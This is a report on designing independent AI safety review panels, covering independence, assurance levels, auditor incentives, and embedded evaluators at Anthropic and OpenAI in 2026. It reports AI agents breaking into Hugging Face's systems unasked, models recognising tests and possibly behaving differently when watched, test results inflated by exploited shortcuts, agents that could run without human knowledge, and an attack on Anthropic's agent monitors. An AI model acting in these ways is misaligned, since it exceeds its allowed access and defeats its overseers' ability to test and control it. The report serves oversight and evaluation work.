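# Designing an independent AI safety review panel: credibility, objectivity and confidentiality

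## What is an independent AI safety review panel?

An independent AI safety review panel is a group of outside experts who examine an AI developer's safety practices and its unreleased or proprietary systems, then report a judgement to people who cannot examine them, such as legislators, customers, insurers or the general public. The developer is the company that builds the systems. The term "panel" covers both standing bodies and teams that an evaluation organisation sends into a company for a few months. A reviewer is anyone who does the panel's work, whether their job title is auditor, assessor or evaluator.

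METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did work of this kind in autumn 2026. Its staff went into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. They saw internal evidence and published their conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have the opinion of people who saw the evidence, but cannot check much of that evidence themselves.

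Such reviews mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include systems no more than a year behind the best. They define an audit of these systems as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They also require "deep, secure access to non-public information", which distinguishes a panel from a critic who tests the publicly available product. Companies already give similar access to financial auditors, who inspect their books, and to security specialists, who try to break into their networks.

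### Why the developer cannot simply publish

Some of a developer's safety evidence ought to stay secret, so the developer should not simply publish all of it and let anyone judge it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: malicious actors could use some of the evidence, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The danger of misuse is hard to dispute, since a full account of how a model's safeguards against bioweapons requests fail would also be a guide to defeating them. Commercial sensitivity is easier to abuse as a reason, because a company can apply the label to an embarrassing fact as easily as to a valuable one, and readers who have not seen the fact cannot tell which it is.

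Even with complete disclosure, most readers, including legislators, would need an expert to interpret the evidence. According to METR, much of the material that Anthropic withheld from the November report had several plausible readings, and even researchers on both sides were unsure what it showed overall.

Developers also choose which safety information to publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they often issue a "system card" with a new model, which mentions the results of safety tests but can give little detail about how they reached those results. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that public information in general rarely allows an outsider to work out the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

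Publication is still useful because the more a developer publishes, the less readers have to rely on the panel's word. A panel still requires trust, but in the reviewers rather than the developer, which has a financial stake in the outcome. This helps only if readers have better reason to believe the reviewers than to believe the developer.

### How a panel differs from similar bodies

Companies do some of the same work internally. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had a Safety and Security Committee on its board since May 2024, and the board later gave it authority to delay model releases. A panel can usually only report, so the committee has more power, but its members are directors of the company whose work they oversee and do not have to publish their findings. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, promised both internal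 and external scrutiny. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an internal oversight team and an independent board committee, with an external auditor or evaluator as a separate layer. The board committee is independent in a narrower sense than the auditor, because an independent director is separate from the company's managers but still owes duties to the company.

A government testing institute is separate from the developer and publicly funded. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, tests frontier models, often before their release. It answers to ministers, and some of what it learns may not be shared outside government. Official status does not guarantee access to models, because an institute that tests by agreement needs the developer's consent, much as a private panel does. According to a headline carried with ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety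 concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025, is a quite different kind of panel. Its forty expert members were brought together to assess and summarise existing research. They need no access to companies' secrets, and anyone who doubts a conclusion can look up the studies behind it. Readers of a safety review panel's report usually cannot check the evidence themselves, so they need to know more about the people who wrote it.

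Most outside testing of frontier AI has so far been shallower than a panel's work. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. Testing can also be rushed. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

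The proposed remedy is embedded evaluation, in which outside reviewers work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. They can observe a model during training and question the people who make decisions about it. Working this closely with the developer makes the evaluation useful, but it also gives readers a new reason to ask whether the reviewers have stayed independent.

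### Credibility and what it rests on

Credibility is the degree to which a reader has good reason to believe the panel's report, whether or not they actually believe it. People may trust a report because of a list of famous names, without good reason for confidence, or distrust one that was done carefully.

A review's credibility depends partly on what the reviewers could see and verify. An assurance level is a stated grade of how much confidence the review supports on that basis. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, the top two of which they considered not yet feasible as of January 2026. At the lower levels, reviewers rely heavily on what the developer tells them, while at the highest they can rule out material deception by the developer. Where reviewers cannot verify a fact, they may have to ask the developer for an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true, which they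 may then cite. An attestation puts the developer on record, but the reviewers are still relying on the developer's word.

A review panel is independent if it has no ties of money, appointment, career or access that would reward a particular finding. More than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, proposed minimum requirements in a public letter of 18 September 2026, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They said frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluation organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment to it should depend on its findings.

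Ties based on access are harder to see than financial ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. Career ties are even harder to see, because the reward may be a job that nobody has offered yet. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, a set time that must pass before someone moves between a developer and a body that reviews it.

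A finding is objective if it follows from the evidence and other competent reviewers would reach it too. A reviewer with no ties to the developer can still produce biased findings, for example by assuming that all frontier AI is reckless and treating every ambiguous result as evidence of that. This bias should concern developers as much as bias in their favor concerns the public.

Acknowledged expertise is competence that other specialists in the field recognise. This recognition matters because lay readers cannot test a reviewer's skill themselves and must rely on the opinion of people who can.

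Confidentiality is the duty to keep a developer's non-public information from people not entitled to it, along with the practical measures for doing so. One such measure is a clean team, a small group whose members may see secret material but may not hold any role in which they could use it. Another is redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication. Confidentiality matters because a developer that fears leaks will show the panel less. It does little directly to increase readers' confidence in the report, and redaction can reduce that confidence.

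A panel can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose a developer asks a panel of retired judges whether its model would ever help with a cyberattack. The judges have no shares in the company and no hope of a job there. They run the developer's standard test, watch the model refuse every request, and report that it is safe. The panel is independent, but its finding is unreliable because the judges don't know that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned, in a statement quoted by NPR, that models are becoming so aware of their situation that it is getting hard to test them in conditions where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

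Suppose the panel's members are specialists who know this problem well, but their employer makes its money by selling the developer's model. They design a better test, and its result is ambiguous. Despite their skill, they could still choose the interpretation that suits their employer.

The ties in that second case have a real counterpart. Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff Anthropic chose as embedded evaluators, already had a large commercial partnership with the company. In December 2025, Anthropic announced an expansion of the partnership, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and sell joint products to business customers. Nobody has shown that the partnership has influenced any finding. But it fits the description of "other significant commercial business" in the researchers' letter, so readers have reason to be cautious, however skilled the evaluators are.

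It is hard to find reviewers who are both expert and independent in such a young field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

### The pledges of September to November 2026

Embedded evaluation went from proposal to practice in about two months. Over the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that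 the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's evaluators likewise work inside the company, but they are there by invitation and do not have a regulator's power behind them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access on the same day. On 18 September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic would fund Faculty's work directly for the time being. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that many details were still unsettled.

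President Trump then signed the White House accord on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The accord extended the idea of outside review from two developers to most of the large American ones, but in a weaker form. Each company agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator but did not promise employee-like access. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and it leaves open whether any of this should later become law.

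On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their report on AI-driven research appeared three weeks later.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that each took on a particular question, such as whether a model could covertly work against its developers. Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*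 (2026) that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but judged the pledge unmet. The critics have the stronger case on the ordinary meaning of "employee-like". OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and told NPR that it expected to deepen them.

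OpenAI also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, and its critics and competitors agree. Anthropic had said in September that there was no standard for what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report it. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluations, but only for organisations that choose to adopt it. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation on frontier AI should include embedded evaluators. Until a law or an agreed standard sets the terms, each developer negotiates its own with each panel, so a reader who learns that a company has "embedded evaluators" still has to find out what those evaluators could see.

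## When does a panel's report deserve belief?

Readers need to know what the reviewers could see because a panel can issue a clean report, one that identifies no serious flaw, even when the developer has one. Such a report is evidence of safety only to the extent that the panel would have reported a serious flaw if there were one. The retired judges imagined earlier would have called the model safe whether or not it behaved differently outside the test, so their report is almost no evidence about that danger.

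### From a flaw to a published finding

Let d stand for the chance that a panel would report a serious flaw if one existed. The panel would have to be able to see the flaw, recognise it, be willing to say so, and be free to say so in public. These steps can be called access, skill, independence and publication. Give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded, and d is their product:

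d = access × skill × independence × publication

Because the factors multiply, d can never be higher than the lowest of them. Anthropic sets much the same requirements for evaluators, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists as expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish.

Poor access can make the other three factors irrelevant. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, but the point about timing is valid regardless. Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden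 objective. The team that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

A reviewer with full access can still test badly. A model's score depends partly on how much text it is allowed to process and on its harness, the software that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit. A reviewer who stopped at the lower limit would have made the model look weaker and safer than it was. Careless testing can also overstate a model's ability. In METR's raw results, GPT-5.4 appeared able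 to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

The skill factor is particularly hard to judge when models recognise tests. In a test OpenAI describes, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by indicating that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of those samples that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. Such awareness makes even a good result weaker evidence, as Apollo Research (2026) warned.

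Independence affects whether reviewers who have recognised a flaw will report it. Payment by the developer, or the wish to be invited back, may discourage them. Nobody outside the panel can directly observe how willing reviewers are to report flaws, so readers have to infer it from the ties that reviewers disclose. For example, NPR reports that METR has disclosed close personal relationships between some people working on one of its evaluations and AI company staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a reader may reasonably think it slightly less likely that those reviewers would report a flaw.

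Reviewers who are willing to publish their findings may still need the developer's consent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without it. Terms differ even within one company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish and METR does not, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions of METR's reports. Even a reader who trusts both organisations equally should therefore be less reassured when SecureBio publishes no concerns than when METR publishes none.

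Several factors can be low at once. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, under limits that better researchers would also have faced. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers worked on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers also had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

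### How much risk a clean report leaves

Suppose a reader thinks, before any review, that there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious flaw. Call this chance p, and assume for the moment that the panel never raises a false alarm. Now imagine 1,000 developers in the same position. Two hundred have a serious flaw, and the panel reports a fraction d of them. The other flawed developers receive clean reports, and so do all 800 sound ones. The remaining risk after a clean report is the share of clean reports that went to flawed developers:

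remaining risk = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

A fairly good panel might score 0.8 for access, 0.8 for skill, 0.9 for independence and 0.9 for publication, which makes d about 0.52. The panel reports 104 of the 200 flawed developers and misses 96, so 96 of its 896 clean reports, or about 11%, are wrong. If independence and publication each fall to 0.5, d drops to 0.16 and the share of clean reports that are wrong rises to about 17%, only slightly below the 20% risk the reader started with. All of these numbers are illustrative.

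| Access | Skill | Independence | Publication | d | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 15% |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 5% |

The third and fourth rows show two ways to improve the weak panel. Perfect access and skill reduce the remaining risk to 16%, while raising independence alone to 0.9 reduces it to 15%. A developer that responds to doubts about its reviewers' independence by giving them more data may therefore do little to reassure anyone. Reaching 5% requires about 0.94 on every factor, which is difficult for a young field.

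Two people can fully agree about the quality of a review and still disagree about whether the developer is safe, because they started with different estimates of the risk. Someone who began at 50% would still put the risk at about 33% after a clean report from the better panel.

Real panels raise false alarms, but these barely change the meaning of a clean report. If the better panel wrongly reported a flaw at one sound developer in ten, the 11% would become 12%. Correlated failures are a bigger problem. Two panels that each had a d of 0.52 would together catch about 77% of flaws if their misses were unrelated, but if the developer withheld the same records from both, the second panel would add little. Failures can also be correlated within one review. A developer that knows about a flaw may both withhold the relevant documents and press for redactions, so a reader who assumes the developer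 is cooperative will set d too high.

The formula also doesn't cover flaws that appear after the review. A developer can give a model a new tool or relax a safety filter, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

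Readers need to know how the panel worked to judge the four factors. A panel can tell them briefly by stating its AI Assurance Level (AAL), on a scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Each level combines a depth of access, a length of time and a set of methods. The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

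| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasibility as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

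At AAL-1, reviewers examine one AI system. They query several versions of it, switch its safety filters on and off, and read a limited amount of internal information. They can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious conflicts between the developer's policies and its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The reviewers mostly trust the developer's statements, so they would miss deliberate concealment, as well as abilities that only sophisticated testing can reveal and any system the developer had not mentioned.

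At AAL-2, reviewers rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see some of the system's internal workings, samples of training logs and records of the developer's computing use. They interview staff from several departments, repeat some of the developer's own tests, and check that the model under review is the one the public uses. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good test results, and differences between written policy and actual practice. A panel might conclude that it had reproduced the developer's internal tests of the model's abilities and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. It could still miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas it did not sample.

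AAL-3 would give reviewers full access to every model and the authority to examine any process or decision, with monitoring that continues for years. They should catch most concealment and corner-cutting, and could find large undisclosed training runs if the records of computing power were good enough. The review would still depend on the monitoring tools working and on at least one reviewer being honest and competent, so tampered hardware or collusion could defeat it.

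AAL-4 is for a developer that may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, test the hardware and use logs that reveal any tampering. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs and would miss only wholly new methods of evasion or unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

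A panel's value of d varies from flaw to flaw. An AAL-1 review may be quite likely to catch a model that gives dangerous instructions in a standard test, but it has almost no chance of catching a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a review can be right about a company's best-known product while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. Readers who take that review as a verdict on the whole company will be misled.

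Actual reviews do not match the scheme's levels exactly. METR's access at Anthropic was at least as broad as AAL-2 in several respects, but an AAL-2 review takes months, and METR's report on AI-driven research came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was too short even for AAL-1.

### What the developer needs from the panel

The developer also has to trust the panel, because no law yet requires it to let reviewers in. It has its own reasons to want them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions validating its safety claims and protecting against blind spots. But a developer worries about different failures than the public does, such as a false accusation.

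False alarms greatly affect how far a panel's adverse reports can be trusted. Suppose again that the better panel wrongly reports a serious flaw at one sound developer in ten. Among the 1,000 imaginary developers, it would make 104 correct adverse reports and 80 wrong ones, so only about 56% would be right. If more competent testing and a chance for developers to correct factual errors cut false alarms to one sound developer in fifty, about 87% would be right. Both measures therefore serve the public as well as the developer.

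A developer can also use the right of reply to argue a true finding out of the report, which lowers d. Brundage and colleagues would limit replies to set points in the process and record the company's objections where appropriate. METR (2026) used another safeguard when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publishing both its original review and an updated one that took account of expected changes to the report, and explaining the differences. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before reviewers publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding about poor management, where it mostly protects the company.

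A developer also needs to know that its rivals face the same treatment. A thorough review finds more faults than a shallow one, so the company that gives reviewers the most access can look the most dangerous. Common criteria and stated assurance levels would make the comparison fairer. In November 2026 there was little sign of either, and Mother Jones complained that OpenAI had set different terms for each of its four assessors.

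Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded reviewers could take proprietary information to competitors, and that one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the reviewers at work. This might reassure the developer, but staff may be less frank with a reviewer when a colleague is listening, and the panel would then learn less.

Members of the public want to know that the developer did not shape the result, and have little direct interest in secrecy or in the developer's standing against its rivals. The researchers' letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for reviewers to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the review. It also calls for companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. A developer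 would usually prefer a single verdict, but open disagreement helps readers see how much of a finding depends on one team's judgement.

### Is a weak review worse than none?

Some critics think a weak panel does harm because it gives false comfort. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calls the plan to embed METR at Anthropic a "fig leaf". METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges adds that METR has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can remove the reviewers if they become inconvenient. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced terms that stop it from vetoing METR's findings, which answers part of the complaint. But METR is still much smaller than Anthropic, and Anthropic still has no legal duty to keep the reviewers on.

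In the arithmetic above, a clean report cannot raise the risk from the developer. Even if d is zero, the risk stays at 20%. The harm comes from readers who overestimate the review. Suppose a legislator reads a clean report from the weak panel, with a d of 0.16, and mistakes the panel for an excellent one with a d of 0.9. The legislator will put the remaining risk at about 2% when it is really about 17%. If the legislator's threshold for acting is 10%, they will now do nothing, whereas without the review they would have acted on the original 20%.

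A stated assurance level is meant to prevent this mistake. A report marked AAL-1 carries an explicit warning that the reviewers could not have detected deliberate concealment. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that reports describe the reviewers' identity, scope, methods and access, the integrity of the process, and any checks on the review itself. Reports can also disclose their limits less formally, so that careful readers can allow for them. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR explained that it had asked the company to confirm assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend, and that it could not publish the answers.

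The reply works for careful readers, but many people will see only a headline or an advertisement saying that independent experts reviewed the product. A developer that wants credit for a clean report should therefore have to quote the level with it. Someone would also need to check that panels grade themselves honestly. A weak but plainly labelled review would then be better than none, because it still catches some flaws.

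Labels do not address another part of Gyges's objection, that voluntary review may take the place of real regulation. A legislature could know that a review was weak and still treat it as a reason to wait. The evidence so far is thin and suggests otherwise. METR's report on AI-driven research at Anthropic alarmed people in the field, and NPR found that some were calling for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors. But that report contained worrying news, and a reassuring one might well have had the opposite effect.

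## Who should choose and pay the reviewers?

A panel's willingness to report a flaw depends partly on who hired it. In most industries, the company under review chooses and pays its own reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market that worked differently. They tested another arrangement on several hundred Indian factories, and their results are unusually direct evidence of how much it matters who hires the reviewer.

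### How payment can bias an honest reviewer

Payment can bias a review even when nobody takes a bribe or lies. Reviewers make many judgement calls, such as which tests to run, when to stop looking, and whether to call a weakness "serious" or "moderate". A reviewer with something to lose may lean slightly towards the client each time. AI reviews are vulnerable to this bias because much of the evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

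The most obvious risk to a reviewer that criticises a developer is losing repeat business. Suppose a review organisation earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects five more years of work. If a harsh finding raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, publishing it costs the organisation $1 million on average, or a full year's fee. This incentive exists even if the developer threatens no one. Studies of credit rating agencies provide some evidence of the effect. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

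A reviewer who charges nothing may still fear losing access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment that relied on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any of the four could refuse access next time. METR's Elizabeth Barnes has written that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has still reported problems. It concluded from that assessment that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and, as GovAI recounts, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Six months later Anthropic was in talks with METR about embedded evaluation. This record is only mildly reassuring, because a developer may mind a list of fixable faults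 much less than a verdict that it should stop training a model.

Side contracts give the client another way to reward or punish a reviewer. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. One scandal cannot show how often consulting fees corrupt audits, but American legislators took the risk seriously enough to restrict the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. They still let companies hire their own auditors, and they declined to make companies change auditors regularly, although three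 former heads of the US financial markets regulator had testified in favour of regular changes.

Shopping for a lenient reviewer can bias findings even if every reviewer is sincere. If five review teams, judging separately, each have a 50% chance of calling an ambiguous test result serious, a developer assigned one team at random has a 50% chance of a clean report. If the developer can sound out all five first, it has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that would clear it. Strict teams will also win fewer contracts over time, so the lenient ones will grow. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping. These would stop a developer from favouring whichever team accepts the least access or the tightest limits on publication, but the developer could still choose a team for its leniency.

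### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside pollution audits since 1996. Factories with high pollution potential hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But in a study by Duflo and colleagues, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

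Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
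- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

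Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors were making numbers up. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

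The figures also give a rough value for d, the chance that a reviewer reports a problem that exists. Under the old system, re-checks found about 44% of readings over the limit and auditors reported about 16%, so d was around 0.35. Under the new system, the figures were about 39% and 33%, so d was about 0.86. These estimates assume that auditors reported no false violations. The auditors had the same instruments and right of entry under both systems, so most of the improvement must have come from auditors being more willing to do the work and report the result.

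In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest people.

Factories cut pollution in response to the more truthful reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at those under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator treated extreme pollution much more severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases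 where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would help less if factories could still reward leniency with another contract.

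### How far the result carries over to AI

The behaviour of the 15 firms that worked under both systems is probably the most useful result for AI. It suggests that a reviewer's good character, or a record of honest work elsewhere, is not enough to settle worries about who hired them. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to AI. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories in Gujarat all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and nobody has shown that AI reviewers fabricate results on a similar scale.

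Random assignment would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and any of them could test the same waste water. Frontier AI has a handful of review organisations with different specialities, and a biology team cannot replace one that studies whether models deceive their developers. If only two or three teams are qualified for a job, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them and not worry about which one is assigned. Frequent reassignment would also waste the time a team spends learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such settings. This fits GovAI's recommendation that embedded evaluation should be continuous, but long assignments also give reviewers more time to become attached to their hosts.

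One advantage of a small field is that each reviewer has a more visible reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues point out that, in recent American experience, even very concentrated audit markets have failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

AI findings are also harder to re-check. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later. A second AI reviewer could run the same test on a stored copy of the model and compare the scores, which would at least catch a reviewer who had skipped the work. But much of an AI review consists of judgements on which two good reviewers may disagree, such as whether a developer supervises its agents adequately. A bonus for matching the second reviewer would therefore be a bad idea, because it would encourage the first to guess what the second was likely to think, and a reviewer who gave an unusual but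 correct warning would lose money.

The factories cleaned up because truthful reports exposed them to penalties. A panel's report on an AI developer does not yet lead to comparable penalties, so changing how reviewers are hired might make reports more honest without changing developers' behavior much.

### Accenture and METR

Under its agreement with Accenture, Anthropic both chooses and pays the reviewer. It regards the payment as temporary, and said in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can review other developers and Anthropic can bring in other reviewers. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over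 five years to build capacity for this work.

Anthropic deserves some credit for stating the problem in its own announcement. But the lack of a pooled fund explains only why Anthropic is paying the reviewer, not why it also chose the reviewer. It could have asked an outside body to choose and still paid the bill. That would have been slower, and Anthropic moved quickly, naming Accenture six days after Amodei's essay.

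The agreement appears to meet the conditions on ownership and payment in the researchers' letter of 18 September, since there is no sign that Anthropic owns or governs Accenture or that the fee depends on what Accenture finds. But it fails the letter's condition on other commercial business. Besides the joint sales and training programme of December 2025, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture therefore depends on Claude for its own programmers' work and earns money by helping other companies adopt it, and an alarming report on Claude could damage both.

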